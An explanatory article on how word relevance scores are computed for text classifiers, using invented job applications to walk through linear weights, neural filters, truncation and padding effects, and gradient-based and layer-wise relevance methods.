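# Word Relevance Scores for Text Classifiers, with Job Applications as the Example

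## Text classifiers, word features and relevance scores

A text classifier is a program that assigns a document to one of several classes. Mail services use text classifiers to separate spam from ordinary mail, and many employers use them to sort job applications into "invite" (worth an interview) and "reject". A relevance score measures how much one word in a document counted for or against a class. A positive score for "invite" means that the word counted towards an interview, and a negative score means that it counted against one. Researchers also call these scores attributions, importances or saliencies.

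The simplest classifiers compute word relevance scores as part of making a prediction, but neural networks require a separate method to produce them, and more than one such method exists.

### Learning from past applications

A developer trains the classifier on past applications instead of writing the sorting rules by hand. The developer labels each application with its outcome, then runs a training procedure that adjusts the classifier's internal numbers until its output matches the labels as closely as possible. The trained classifier applies the same numbers to new applications.

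Developers choose different labels for hiring models. Parasurama and Sedoc (2021), in *Degendering Resumes for Fair Algorithmic Resume Screening*, worked with 709,000 résumés from eight American IT firms and trained a screening model to predict whether the applicant got a callback. Cowgill (2020), in *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms*, studied a large company whose algorithm predicted which candidates would pass its interviews. Li, Raymond and Bergman (2024), in *Hiring as Exploration*, built a model for a Fortune 500 firm that estimated whether an applicant would receive and accept an offer if interviewed.

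The choice of label affects what every word score means. If the label is a callback, a positive score for a word means roughly that recruiters tended to call people who used it, whether or not the recruiters were right. Interview results are a better guide to quality, but they are incomplete because the firm never learns how the people it turned away would have done. Li and colleagues treat this as a missing-data problem and use three separate statistical approaches to address it. Word scores cannot correct these flaws in the data, and at best they accurately reflect what the classifier learned from it.

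### A linear classifier, worked by hand

A feature is an input to the classifier, and a word feature is an input that stands for a word in the document. The plainest set of word features is the bag of words: ignore the order of the text, and count how often each word of a fixed vocabulary occurs. A linear classifier multiplies each count by a weight, which it learned in training, and adds a constant:

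score = (weight₁ × count₁) + (weight₂ × count₂) + … + constant

An invented application to a hospital reads, in full, "Ward nurse, managed night ward, no certificate." In this example, the constant is −2.1 and the hospital invites anyone whose score is above zero.

| Word | Count | Weight | Weight × count | With a sixth of the constant added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ward | 2 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.45 |
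| nurse | 1 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 0.75 |
| managed | 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 | −0.05 |
| night | 1 | −0.3 | −0.3 | −0.65 |
| no | 1 | −0.2 | −0.2 | −0.55 |
| certificate | 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.55 |

The products, which are already the relevance scores, add up to 2.6. The constant lowers the total to 0.5, and the applicant gets an interview. Without "certificate", the score would have dropped by exactly 0.9, to −0.4, and the hospital would have rejected the application. Without "managed", the score would have dropped to 0.2, and the applicant would still have got an interview. Relevance scores divide up the score, but the decision depends only on which side of the cutoff the score falls. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026), an audit of language models as résumé screeners, found the same gap in much larger systems, where a model may change a résumé's score without changing its shortlist recommendation. The products don't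 add up to a probability either. A logistic classifier, the type that Li and colleagues used, follows a curve to convert the score into a probability, here about 62 percent.

The constant doesn't belong to any word, so the scoring method needs a rule for it. *What is Relevant in a Text Document?* (Arras, Horn and colleagues, 2016) divides it equally among the distinct words in the document, as in the last column of the table. Those scores add up to exactly 0.5, but "managed" changes from a small point in the applicant's favour to a small point against. *Exploring text datasets by visualizing relevant words* (Horn, Arras and colleagues, 2017) instead divides the constant by the size of the whole vocabulary. With tens of thousands of words in the vocabulary, each share is negligible, and nearly all of the constant goes to words the applicant never wrote. Both conventions are defensible, and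 the classifier is the same under either. So even here, where all the arithmetic is visible, the sign of a weak word's score can depend on which convention is used.

Most practical systems also replace the raw count with a weighted count called tf-idf, which multiplies a word's frequency in the document by the logarithm of (number of documents ÷ number of documents containing the word). The logarithm is 0 for a word that occurs in every application, so that word has no effect, and it is larger for rarer words. The relevance score is still weight times value, but it may now be large because the value is large, even if the weight is not. Arras and colleagues trained a linear classifier of this kind on newsgroup posts and found the pronoun "she" among the most relevant words for the medicine group, because a single post used it 18 times.

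### Why the scores go to words

For practical reasons, relevance scores usually divide a decision among words rather than letters, sentences or whole sections of a résumé. A bag-of-words classifier receives only word counts, so word scores divide the decision among its actual inputs. The applicant wrote the words and can recognise or dispute them. A reader can find each word in the text, usually in a heat map, where the background colour shows the sign and size of the word's score. Anyone with access to the classifier can also delete a word and rerun the classifier.

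These advantages remain even when the classifier's own features are less readable. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) argue in *Why Should I Trust You?* that an explanation should use a representation people understand, such as the presence or absence of a word, "regardless of the actual features used by the model". In one of their examples, a classifier that separated posts about atheism from posts about Christianity reached 94 percent accuracy on held-out data, but the word scores for one post put weight on "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which come from the message headers. "Posting" occurred in 22 percent of the training examples, and 99 percent of those belonged to the atheism class. Nobody could have spotted this problem from the accuracy figure, but anyone who reads English can see from the word scores that the classifier is relying on a word that has nothing to do with atheism.

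Scoring single words has drawbacks, and the nurse's application shows the worst of them. The phrase "no certificate" discloses a missing qualification, yet it raised the score by 0.7, presumably because most people who wrote "certificate" in the past data had one. A bag of words gives a word the same score regardless of its position or the words next to it. One remedy is to count runs of consecutive words, called n-grams, so that "no certificate" can have its own negative weight. Horn and colleagues add two-word combinations in this way, but only distinctive ones, because the number of possible pairs grows very fast. Synonyms are a second problem, because a bag of words treats "RN" and "nurse" as unrelated. *A challenge-based survey of e-recruitment recommendation systems* (Mashayekhi, Li and colleagues, 2022) lists this "semantic gap", in which different people use different terms for the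 same thing, among the common problems of recruitment data.

Many newer models process text as tokens, which may be whole words or pieces of words. A rare word such as "phlebotomist" may be split into three or four tokens, each with its own relevance score. Getting a score for the whole word requires adding or averaging the token scores, and these two methods can rank words differently.

Some influences on a decision cannot be attributed to any word. *Can AI Judge You?* tested four language models on picking the better of two résumés, and all four picked the stronger one significantly more often when it came second. Two of the models picked the stronger résumé less than half the time when it came first. Colouring the words in either résumé by relevance would not reveal this effect of order.

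### Neural classifiers and hidden features

Neural networks keep some of the information that a bag of words discards. *Convolutional Neural Networks for Sentence Classification* (Kim, 2014) describes a convolutional network small enough to follow from input to output.

The network first replaces each word with an embedding, a list of numbers (300 in Kim's experiments) that an earlier program had computed from 100 billion words of news text. Words that occur in similar surroundings get similar lists, so a classifier can use a word that was missing from its own training data. For example, the network that Arras and colleagues trained gave relevance to "weightlessness" in a post about space, although the word occurred in none of its training documents. Their linear classifier had to ignore the word. But words that occur in similar surroundings can differ in meaning. In the original embeddings,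 the nearest neighbour of "bad" was "good". The nearest neighbour became "terrible" only after Kim let training on film reviews adjust the embeddings.

The network then applies filters, which are learned pattern detectors that slide along the text. At each position, a filter covers a few consecutive words. It multiplies each number in those words' embeddings by a separate weight, adds the products and a constant, and applies a simple function to the sum, often one that turns negative values into zero. A filter three words wide has 900 such weights. Max-pooling then keeps only each filter's highest value across the text. Kim used 100 filters at each of three widths, so a text of any length (Kim padded the shorter ones) was reduced to 300 numbers. These numbers are hidden features, which the network learned to compute without anyone naming them in advance.

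The output layer multiplies each hidden feature by a weight, sums the products and adds a constant. This is the bag-of-words formula with hidden features in place of word counts. The products are exact relevance scores, as in the table above, but they are scores for 300 unnamed features rather than for words.

To see why they do not pass straight down to the words, suppose that one filter, two words wide, has come to respond to missing qualifications. On the nurse's application it produces these values:

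- "ward nurse": 0
- "nurse managed": 0
- "managed night": 0.1
- "night ward": 0
- "ward no": 0.3
- "no certificate": 1.4

Max-pooling keeps 1.4. If the output weight for "invite" is −1.5, the filter lowers the score by 2.1. Deleting "certificate" leaves 0.3 as the strongest value, so the score rises by 1.65. If only "no" is deleted instead, "ward certificate" becomes a new pair with a value of, say, 0.2, and the score rises by 1.8. These increases add up to 3.45, but deleting both words raises the score by only 1.95 because the strongest value left is 0.1.

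This could not happen in the linear classifier. Deleting "certificate" lowered the score by 0.9, deleting "no" raised it by 0.2, and deleting both lowered it by 0.7, exactly the sum of the two changes. In the network, a word's effect depends on its neighbours and on whether another passage would become the strongest match if the word were deleted, rather than on a weight of its own multiplied by a count. Any method that gives "no" and "certificate" one number each therefore needs a rule for splitting the effect they produce jointly.

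Whether a convolutional network is worth its extra complexity over a linear classifier depends on the task. On twenty newsgroup topics, the best network that Arras and colleagues trained classified 80.19 percent of test posts correctly, against 80.10 percent for the linear classifier. A post's topic is easy to identify from its vocabulary. Researchers have nonetheless trained convolutional networks on hiring documents for years. *Domain Adaptation for Resume Classification Using Convolutional Neural Networks* (2017) applied a design like Kim's to résumés, and *Person-Job Fit* (2018) trained one on past applications to a Chinese technology company.

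The transformer, the design behind today's language models, has no fixed window. It also starts with an embedding for each token, but then recomputes each token's list of numbers as a blend of the lists of other tokens in the text, in proportions it calculates for each document. The network repeats this step, called self-attention, through many layers, so by the upper layers the numbers for "certificate" can also reflect the "no" before it. In the original form, the amount of computation grows with the square of the document's length, so Parasurama and Sedoc used BigBird, a variant built for long documents. Their results give some idea of what a transformer captures beyond vocabulary. They removed names, gendered words and hobbies from résumés and trained models to guess the applicant's gender from the rest. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, a bag-of-words model scored 0.75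 and BigBird scored 0.82.

Recent screening systems often skip the training step and give the résumé to a general language model. *AutoScreen-FW* (2026) describes this practice and argues for models that a company can run on its own machines, because résumés contain personal data. *Rule of Thumb* (2026) computes importance scores for the tokens of résumés that a general model, GPT-4.1-nano, had sorted, even though its method could not query the model freely.

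### Faithful scores and plausible scores

When the scores no longer follow directly from the model's arithmetic, they can be wrong without looking wrong. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish two qualities that earlier work had often conflated. They define faithfulness as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's reasoning process, and plausibility as how convincing the explanation is to people.

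In the nurse's application, the score of +0.9 for "certificate" is faithful but implausible. It is faithful because it is the number that the classifier added, and implausible because any recruiter can see that the applicant has no certificate. A heat map with "no certificate" in red would look far more sensible, but it would misdescribe the classifier and hide the fault that the hospital most needs to know about.

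Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that human judgement should not be used to test faithfulness, because people who could tell whether an explanation matched the model would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. Better decisions by users are also weak evidence that explanations are faithful. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when the classifier is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Its users would soon learn to trust the sensible-looking explanations and perform better, even though the highlights would have nothing to do with how the classifier works.

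Jacovi and Goldberg also point out that heat maps rest on two assumptions, that some parts of the input matter more than others and that the parts contribute independently. A linear classifier on word counts meets the second condition by construction, but the filter for missing qualifications does not. Scores for a neural network will therefore nearly always fail a strict test of faithfulness on some input, so Jacovi and Goldberg propose asking whether scores are faithful enough for a particular model, task or kind of document. That seems sensible, but it requires a way to measure degrees of faithfulness, and researchers have not yet agreed on one. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that researchers can only assess faithfulness through proxies, which rest on different assumptions and whose results can vary with the task and the model.

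Relevance scores can also be misread when they are assigned to features the model never received. *Rule of Thumb* adds the applicant's race, gender and political orientation to the text it explains, although GPT-4.1-nano received only the résumé summary. This may be useful to an auditor, but a high score for gender can then only mean that gender correlates with the model's choices, perhaps through other words, not that the model used gender as an input.

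### One decision and the whole model

A relevance score belongs to one word in one document, but employers and auditors often want a broader summary, such as a list of the words that matter to the classifier in general. The two can differ widely. Suppose that "phlebotomy" has a weight of 3.0 and occurs once in one application out of a thousand, while "nurse" has a weight of 1.1 and occurs once in each of 600. "Phlebotomy" probably decided the result for the one applicant who wrote it, but its average contribution over all applications is 0.003, against 0.66 for "nurse". For this reason, Horn and colleagues warn against summarizing a classifier by its weights alone, and instead add up the products of weight and feature value over all documents of a class. With a neural network, the same word can also score differently from one document to the next. Parasurama and Sedoc give the example of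 "baseball", which may shift the prediction of gender sharply in one résumé and hardly at all in another.

Researchers can also summarise a model without scoring individual decisions. *Who Gets the Callback?* (2025) fitted a linear word model to a language model's callback choices for a large set of job advertisements. This gave a list of the words in advertisements that went with a higher chance of a callback for women. Such a list describes a tendency, and any particular recommendation may have had other causes. An explanation of a single decision may not describe the model's general behaviour either. Ribeiro and colleagues point out that an explanation can match the model closely around one document and still fail to describe it elsewhere.

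A complete and exact list of a classifier's weights does not show who gains from its use. Cowgill could check this because the company let its algorithm override human screeners at random. The algorithm's weight on a trait often differed in sign from the measured effect on candidates with that trait. An algorithm may penalize inexperience and still get more inexperienced applicants into interviews if the human screeners had penalized it more heavily.

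## How documents are cut or padded to a fixed length

A bag of words has one slot for each word in the vocabulary, so a short letter and a long CV give a classifier the same number of inputs. Neural networks that process text in order receive one embedding per token, so their input grows with the document. Developers usually set a fixed length, then cut longer documents to fit (truncation) and fill shorter ones with empty tokens (padding). Both can change the classifier's decision, and words removed by truncation cannot have a relevance score.

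### Why networks train on inputs of equal length

Programs cut or pad documents to a fixed length mainly for speed. Graphics processors work fastest on many documents at once. A program passes them the documents as a batch, a rectangular block of numbers with one row per document and one column per token position, so every row must have the same length. *Introduction to Neural Transfer Learning with Transformers for Social Science Text Analysis* (2021) notes that software for BERT, an early and still widely used transformer, typically requires every input to have the same length.

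Some networks also contain parts of a fixed size. For example, a network may join all the token embeddings into one long list and give each number its own weight. With 400 tokens of 300 numbers each, a single hidden feature needs 120,000 weights, and none of them would apply to a 401st token. BERT is limited instead by its position codes, which are lists of numbers that mark where each token stands. It adds one to each embedding, and training produced only 512 of them. Two positions go to markers that the software inserts, which leaves 510 for the text.

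Other designs don't need one fixed length for all documents. Arras and colleagues cut their newsgroup posts to 400 tokens only to simplify training, since max-pooling would have let their convolutional network process posts of any length. A recurrent network processes a text one token at a time and updates a running memory, so it can continue until the text ends. A transformer needs equal lengths only within a batch, so batching documents of similar length requires little padding, and processing them one at a time requires none.

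### Two applications and a limit of 400 tokens

A program first splits each document into tokens. The developer chooses a token limit, usually after checking how long the documents are and how much the hardware can hold, and the program cuts or pads each document to that length. It then builds a mask, a list with a 1 for each real token and a 0 for each padding position, so that later calculations can ignore the padding.

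A limit in tokens allows less text than the same limit in words. English words averaged roughly 1.3 tokens in the texts used for the experiments in *Where in the Input Does a One-Pass Decision Encoder Look?* (Khan and T, 2026). At that rate, 400 tokens is about 300 words, less than a page of dense text.

An invented application to the hospital has 650 tokens, with a 250-token letter followed by a 400-token CV. The program has to drop 250 tokens, and the developer can choose where they come from.

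| What the program keeps | Letter | CV | What the classifier never receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 400 tokens | all 250 | first 150 | last 250 tokens of the CV |
| Last 400 tokens | none | all 400 | the whole letter |
| First 100 and last 300 | first 100 | last 300 | last 150 tokens of the letter, first 100 of the CV |

Many applicants put their current job near the top of the CV and their certificates near the bottom. Keeping the start would lose the certificates, and keeping both ends could lose the current job. Keeping the end looks best for this applicant only because the CV is exactly as long as the limit. If the applicant had put the letter after the CV, keeping the end would have removed most of the work history.

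Keeping both ends also puts two words side by side that were apart in the application. The hundredth token of the letter now comes right before the 101st token of the CV, and a filter two words wide processes them as a phrase. If the first were "no" and the second "certificate", the filter for missing qualifications would respond to a phrase that appears nowhere in the application.

Truncation also affects training. The recruiters who produced the labels presumably saw whole applications. If they invited people because of certificates on the second page, but the classifier received only the first page, it can learn to predict those invitations only from words on the first page. Some of its weights will then reflect words that tend to accompany a certificate, and so will the relevance scores.

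A second application has 120 tokens. The program keeps all of them and adds 280 padding positions, so the mask has 120 ones and 280 zeros. The classifier receives the full text, but the padding can change its prediction if the network does not use the mask.

### How padding can change a prediction

Some networks average each hidden feature over all positions, including padding. Suppose an application has 120 real tokens and is padded to 400, and a feature averages 0.5 over the real tokens and is zero on padding. The feature sums to 60, so its average over all 400 positions is 0.15 instead of 0.5. If the output layer multiplies this average by 2 and adds −0.6, the score falls from 0.4 to −0.3, and the applicant is rejected instead of interviewed because the application was short.

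Max-pooling avoids the dilution, but it can select padding instead of text. If a filter has a constant of 0.2 and the padding embedding is all zeros, the filter outputs 0.2 on a window that contains only padding. If the best window in the real text reaches only 0.15, max-pooling picks the padding. With an output weight of −1.5, the filter then lowers the score by 0.3 instead of 0.225. The difference is small, but no word produced the 0.3, and tracing it back through the network will lead to padding positions. The filter's pooled output can't fall below 0.2 for a short, padded application, but it can for the 650-token application, which has no padding after truncation.

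Self-attention has a similar weakness, because its blending proportions add up to 1 and unmasked padding takes a share of the total. A correctly applied mask fixes all of these errors. The average then divides by 120, max-pooling skips windows made of padding, and self-attention gives padding a proportion of zero.

Reddy and Reddy (2019), in *Effects of padding on LSTMs and CNNs*, measured how the placement of padding affects accuracy. They took 157,860 tweets labelled positive or negative and padded each to 93 words, the length of the longest. They trained a convolutional network and an LSTM, a common kind of recurrent network, once with the padding before the text and once with it after. The convolutional network classified 75.0 percent of test tweets correctly with padding before the text and 74.9 percent with padding after it. The LSTM classified 80.3 percent correctly with padding before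 the text but only 50.1 percent with padding after it, no better than random guessing.

Reddy and Reddy compare the trailing zeros to a silence during which a listener forgets what the speaker said. With padding after the text, the LSTM also scored only 50.0 percent on its training tweets, so the zeros had kept it from learning the task. The paper doesn't mention a mask, which would have made the software skip the padding and probably prevented the failure. The result is therefore evidence against unmasked padding rather than against recurrent networks. Newer models can also be sensitive to padding. *Deep learning for RNA secondary structure determination* describes a trained network whose accuracy varied considerably when researchers padded the same RNA sequences to different lengths.

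### Keeping the start, the end or both

*How to Fine-Tune BERT for Text Classification?* (Sun, Qiu and colleagues, 2019) is the standard comparison of truncation rules for BERT. The team trained BERT to tell positive from negative IMDb film reviews and to sort Chinese news articles from Sogou into six topics. They kept the first 510 tokens of each document, the last 510, or the first 128 and the last 382. They also tried splitting each document into 510-token chunks, running BERT on every chunk and combining the results.

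| Method | Errors on film reviews (%) | Errors on news (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Start only | 5.63 | 2.58 |
| End only | 5.44 | 3.17 |
| Both ends | 5.42 | 2.43 |
| Chunks, averaged | 5.89 | 2.83 |
| Chunks, highest value of each feature | 5.71 | 2.47 |
| Chunks, combined by self-attention | 5.49 | 2.65 |

Keeping both ends gave the fewest errors on both collections, but the margins were small. On the 25,000 test reviews, it misclassified about 50 fewer than keeping only the start. Only 12.69 percent of the reviews exceeded 512 tokens, so the choice of rule hardly affected the rest. Of the news articles, 46.23 percent exceeded that length, and keeping only the end did clearly worse than keeping only the start. Reviewers often finish with a verdict, whereas journalists put the main facts first, which would explain why keeping only the end gave different results on the two collections.

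Later work found no general rule either. *Investigating Text Shortening Strategy in BERT* (2024) used a much shorter limit of 70 tokens. Keeping the first 70 tokens worked better than keeping some from each end, and gave 91.93 percent accuracy, compared with 92.35 percent for the full text. The paper attributes its disagreement with Sun and colleagues to the type of document or the length of the cut.

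A network that receives part of a document can also score lower than a much simpler classifier that receives all of it. *Text Guide* (2021) proposes keeping the passages that contain important words, wherever they appear. On one of its data sets, the small transformer ALBERT scored 0.759 with the start of each text, 0.772 with both ends and 0.780 with the selected passages. A bag-of-words classifier given the whole text scored 0.799. RoBERTa, a stronger transformer, scored 0.855 with selected passages, so a better network could make up for the missing text.

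None of these collections contains job applications. An employer would need to run the same comparison on its own files, and repeat it if applicants started using a new form with the sections in a different order.

### Chunks and longer limits

Splitting a document into chunks lets the classifier process every token. The 650-token application would become one chunk of 400 tokens and another of 250 tokens with 150 padding positions. How the developer combines the chunk results again affects how much each word can count. If the program averages the two results equally, a token in the shorter chunk has more influence, on average, than one in the longer chunk. If the program takes the highest value of each feature, only the chunk that supplies that value has influence through that feature. A chunk boundary can also separate "no" from "certificate", though overlapping chunks reduce that risk.

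Recent systems differ in how much of the document their chunks cover. *EpiLens* (2026) compares its own retrieval-based system for epidemiology papers with a simpler classifier, which splits papers longer than its encoder's limit into windows and averages the results. *A Channel-Boosted Multi-Agent System with Iterative Consultation for Document Sensitivity Classification* (2026) processes only two windows of 256 tokens per document, to keep the amount of computation fixed. *Classifying long legal documents using short random chunks* (2025) uses randomly chosen chunks. If a hiring system drew new chunks at each run, a word in an application could have a score in one run and none in the next.

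The clearest recent measurements come from document search rather than classification, and they disagree. *ItColBERT* (2026), which presents an Italian search model, found that a 512-token limit had cut every document in one test collection, so the models encoded only 20.2 percent of the tokens. Indexing overlapping chunks instead, with no retraining, raised the ranking score by 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1. But in *Context is Gold to find the Gold Passage* (2025), overlapping windows scored 25.4 on a collection of long company reports, while feeding each complete report to the same model scored 43.1. This surprised the researchers because the reports exceeded the 8,192-token length used in the model's training.

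That model was ModernBERT, a newer encoder (a transformer that turns a text into lists of numbers rather than writing a reply). Its limit of 8,192 tokens is long enough for nearly any job application. Whether the extra length improves classification is less clear. In *Beyond Token Limits*, Sebők, Kovács and colleagues (2025) sorted laws, speeches and news in five languages into 21 policy topics. All 40,000 test documents had at least 512 tokens. They tested Longformer, a transformer built for long inputs, with limits of 512, 1,024 and 2,048 tokens and found no significant difference. A larger ordinary model with a limit of 512 tokens did better than Longformer.

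This probably has more to do with policy topics than with length limits. A bill on hospitals mentions hospitals throughout, so its first page is enough to identify the topic. But a nursing licence may appear on only one line of a CV, and if that line is cut, the classifier has no other evidence of the licence.

### Evidence late in the text

Khan and T tested this situation, though not on CVs. They studied Laya, a public model built on ModernBERT that answers multiple-choice questions about a text. Its released version accepts 512 tokens in total, although the underlying encoder could take far more. The question and answer options use some of those tokens, which left between 444 and 485 for the text in the experiments. A developer who writes longer option descriptions therefore leaves less room for the text, even without changing the limit.

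Khan and T placed each of 177 short texts with known answers at various points in longer documents made of irrelevant sentences, to control where the decisive passage stood. When the passage lay beyond the cut, Laya answered correctly 26.4 percent of the time, compared with 27.0 percent for random guessing and 35.6 percent for always giving the most common answer. Laya's stated confidence averaged 0.57 whether the passage was missing or present, so an operator could not have used it to find the affected documents. The software records a warning when it shortens a text, but it does so even if the cut removed nothing that mattered.

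Even with the decisive passage within the limit, Laya's accuracy fell from about 60 percent when the passage came first to 38 percent when 100 tokens of office boilerplate preceded it. Raising the limit to 2,048 tokens did not fix this. Training on long documents raised accuracy on passages within the limit to 68 percent, but those documents contained the same kind of filler as the test. When Khan and T used encyclopedic sentences as filler instead, the advantage over a version trained on short texts fell from 27.6 points to 13.2, and it disappeared when they used texts from the other tasks.

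The study tested one model on artificial documents labelled by a language model, so its percentages should not be applied to hiring. But a classifier trained mostly on short texts may still handle a CV worse because a 250-token covering letter comes before it, even when both fit well within the length limit.

Screeners based on general language models seldom need to cut an application, since those models accept far longer texts. Their performance can still depend on where the relevant information appears in a long input, according to earlier research cited by Sebők and colleagues. *Can AI Judge You?* describes a related problem, but it involves the order of two résumés rather than the position of a sentence within one.

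### Length limits in job-matching models

Published job-matching models often apply separate limits to different parts of a résumé. Qin, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *An Enhanced Neural Network Approach to Person-Job Fit in Talent Recruitment*, trained a recurrent model on about 1.5 million applications to the Chinese technology company Baidu. The model accepts at most 18 work or project experiences per résumé, of up to 300 words each, and at most 18 requirements per job advertisement, of up to 30 words each. The program removes anything over these limits.

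These limits are far above the length of the average résumé, which listed 4.6 experiences of 107 words, or about 486 words in all, against a maximum of 5,400. If the program padded every résumé to the full size, about 91 percent of the positions would be empty, so leaving out the mask would do far more damage than cutting the text. The limits also affect applicants unevenly. A 600-word description of one job loses half its words, while the same number of words divided among three jobs may all be kept.

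Jiang, Ye and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Effective Representations for Person-Job Fit by Feature Fusion*, built a model for a recruitment platform at the Chinese company Ping An. They cut or pad each sentence of a résumé to a fixed length and each résumé to a fixed number of sentences, but they do not state either limit. A separate part of the program extracts facts such as the university, skills and years of work from the whole résumé, so a qualification in a dropped sentence can still influence the match. A heat map of the sentences alone would not show this influence.

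Their model also uses past decisions on up to 20 earlier applications to the job and up to 5 by the candidate. It receives a code for each decision, "accepted" or "rejected", and a third code, "unknown", fills any unused places. Without the third code, an applicant with no history might have looked like one whom every employer had rejected.

### Words beyond the cut

If a classifier keeps only the first 400 tokens of an application, the word "certificate" at position 500 has no relevance score. A score of zero would mean that the classifier received the word and the scoring method assigned it no net contribution. "Certificate" might have a large weight, in which case the applicant could move it from the last page to the first and get an interview. In a linear classifier, moving a word with a weight of zero would not help. An ordinary heat map leaves both words uncoloured, so a recruiter may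 conclude that certificates are unimportant to the classifier. Marking the cut, or greying out the text after it, would prevent this mistake.

The cut can also distort the scores of words before it. Suppose a researcher deletes "ward" from the start of the 650-token application and runs the program again. Every later token moves up one place, and the token at position 401 enters the classifier's input. If that token is "certificate", the classifier's score may rise sharply, and the researcher would wrongly conclude that "ward" had counted against the applicant. Replacing the word with a blank instead of deleting it keeps the other tokens in place. Arras, Horn and colleagues (2016), in *Explaining Predictions of Non-Linear Classifiers in NLP*, did this by setting the word's embedding to zero. However, the network may never have been trained on sentences with a blank in the middle.

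## Tracing a decision back through the network to the words

Anyone with access to a network's weights can calculate relevance scores without changing the text. The calculation works backwards from the class score to the words. Some methods follow gradients, which measure how the score responds to small changes in the input. Others trace the contributions that each layer added up to produce the score. The methods often disagree about a word, mostly because they divide different totals among the words.

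For example, the filter for missing qualifications gave the nurse's phrase "no certificate" a value of 1.4, and an output weight of −1.5 turned this into −2.1 points for "invite". Suppose that "no" supplied 0.9 of the 1.4, "certificate" 0.3 and the filter's constant 0.2. To keep the arithmetic short, suppose also that each embedding has two numbers instead of 300.

| Word | Embedding | Filter weights at its position | Products | Contribution |
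|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | 0.5 and 1.5 | 0.6 and 0.4 | 0.3 and 0.6 | 0.9 |
| certificate | 1.0 and −0.5 | 0.5 and 0.4 | 0.5 and −0.2 | 0.3 |

### Gradients

The gradient for an input number is the rate at which the class score changes when that number changes slightly and everything else stays the same. If the first number of "certificate" rises by 0.01, the filter's value rises by 0.005 and the score for "invite" falls by 0.0075, so the gradient is −0.75. The gradient for the second number is −0.6. Training software already computes gradients to adjust the weights, so getting these takes almost no extra computation.

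Sensitivity analysis, the simplest method, squares each gradient and adds up the squares over the word's embedding:

word score = sum of (gradient)²

"Certificate" scores 0.92 and "no" scores 1.17. The scores of all the words in the document add up to the squared length of the gradient, which measures how steeply the class score changes around it. Arras and colleagues point out that this steepness is not directly related to the amount of evidence for the class. Squaring also removes the sign, so a heat map can't show whether a word helped or hurt the applicant.

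In a linear classifier, the squared gradient is the squared weight. "Phlebotomy", with a weight of 3.0, would score 9.0 for the nurse's application, although the nurse never wrote it. The squared gradient is therefore a reasonable measure of which words could change the classifier's score, but not of which words produced it.

In *Explaining Recurrent Neural Network Predictions in Sentiment Analysis*, Arras, Montavon and colleagues (2017) show the confusion this can cause. They used an LSTM trained on film reviews to rank the words in 2,210 test sentences by their squared gradients for the class "very positive". The top ten included "broken-down", "lackadaisical" and "mournfully".

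Multiplying each gradient by the input number restores the sign:

word score = sum of (input number × gradient)

For "certificate", gradient times input gives (1.0 × −0.75) + (−0.5 × −0.6) = −0.45. "No" gets −1.35. Together they make −1.8, and the remaining −0.3 comes from the filter's constant (0.2 × −1.5). In a linear classifier, gradient times input is weight times count. In a network built only from weighted sums, max-pooling and functions that turn negative values into zero, the scores add up to the class score minus the constants' contribution. In networks with curved functions, they need not add up to this total.

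Both methods fail where small changes to the input don't change the network's output. Suppose a hidden feature rises with evidence of experience but stops rising at 1, and an application contains evidence worth 2. A slight change in any word would leave the feature at 1, so every gradient is zero and every word scores zero, even though the feature may be the main reason the applicant got an interview. In deep networks, gradients can also vary erratically between nearly identical inputs, which makes the scores noisy.

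### Integrated gradients

Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan and colleagues introduced in 2017, deals with flat regions by using gradients from more than one point. The method starts at a reference input, such as a text whose embeddings are all zero, and moves in a straight line to the actual document. It averages the gradient along the way:

score of input number i = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

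Here x is the document, x′ the reference input, f the class score and α the fraction of the distance covered. The integral is the average gradient over the path. For the feature that stops at 1, evidence grows from 0 to 2 along the path. The gradient is 1 for the first half and 0 for the second, so its average is 0.5. Multiplying this average by the total change of 2 gives a score of 1, which equals what the evidence added.

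The scores always add up to the document's class score minus the reference input's class score, just as adding up the slope at every step of a climb gives the total height gained. On "no certificate", integrated gradients gives −1.35 and −0.45, the same as gradient times input, because that phrase stays the filter's strongest match all the way from the blank text. The total is again −1.8, since the filter's constant already lowers the blank text's score by 0.3. A different reference input would give different scores.

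Software approximates the integral by computing gradients at a series of points, so the method is slower than a single backward pass. Most of these points also don't correspond to any text. For example, the point halfway between a blank and "certificate" is a list of numbers that doesn't represent any word, and the network was not trained to handle it.

### Relevance propagation in the convolutional classifier

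Layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP, divides up the class score itself. Bach and colleagues developed it for images in 2015, and Arras and colleagues brought it to text a year later. It treats the score as a fixed quantity of relevance and passes it back one layer at a time, so that the relevance in every layer adds up to the same total. At each unit, the basic rule is:

relevance passed to an input = (that input's contribution ÷ sum of all contributions) × relevance of the unit

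Suppose that the network's score for "invite" is 0.7. A filter for experience, which matched "nurse managed", supplied 2.8, and the filter for missing qualifications supplied −2.1. The output layer has no constant. Arras and colleagues give these steps for a network of this design:

1. Start from the raw class score, before any conversion to a probability, and set the relevance of every other class to zero. Here the starting relevance is 0.7.
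2. Share it among the hidden features in proportion to their contributions. The filter for missing qualifications has a share of −2.1 ÷ 0.7 = −3, and −3 × 0.7 is −2.1. The division cancels out, so each hidden feature simply receives its own contribution.
3. Give all of a hidden feature's relevance to the window that won the max-pooling. "No certificate" receives −2.1, and "ward no", which reached only 0.3, receives nothing.
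4. Share the window's relevance among the numbers in its embeddings, in proportion to their products with the filter weights. The rule first divides the filter's constant equally among all the inputs, so each of the four numbers in this example gets 0.05.
5. Add up the relevance of each word's numbers. If a word belongs to several winning windows, add those amounts too.

Including its share of the constant, "no" contributes 1.0 of the filter's 1.4 and receives a relevance of −1.5. "Certificate" contributes the remaining 0.4 and receives −0.6. The two numbers in the embedding of "certificate" have relevances of −0.825 and +0.225, which partly cancel in the word's score.

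| Method | "no" | "certificate" | Total | What the total represents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared gradient | 1.17 | 0.92 | 2.09 | Steepness, without direction |
| Gradient times input | −1.35 | −0.45 | −1.80 | The filter's contribution without its constant |
| Integrated gradients | −1.35 | −0.45 | −1.80 | The change from a blank text |
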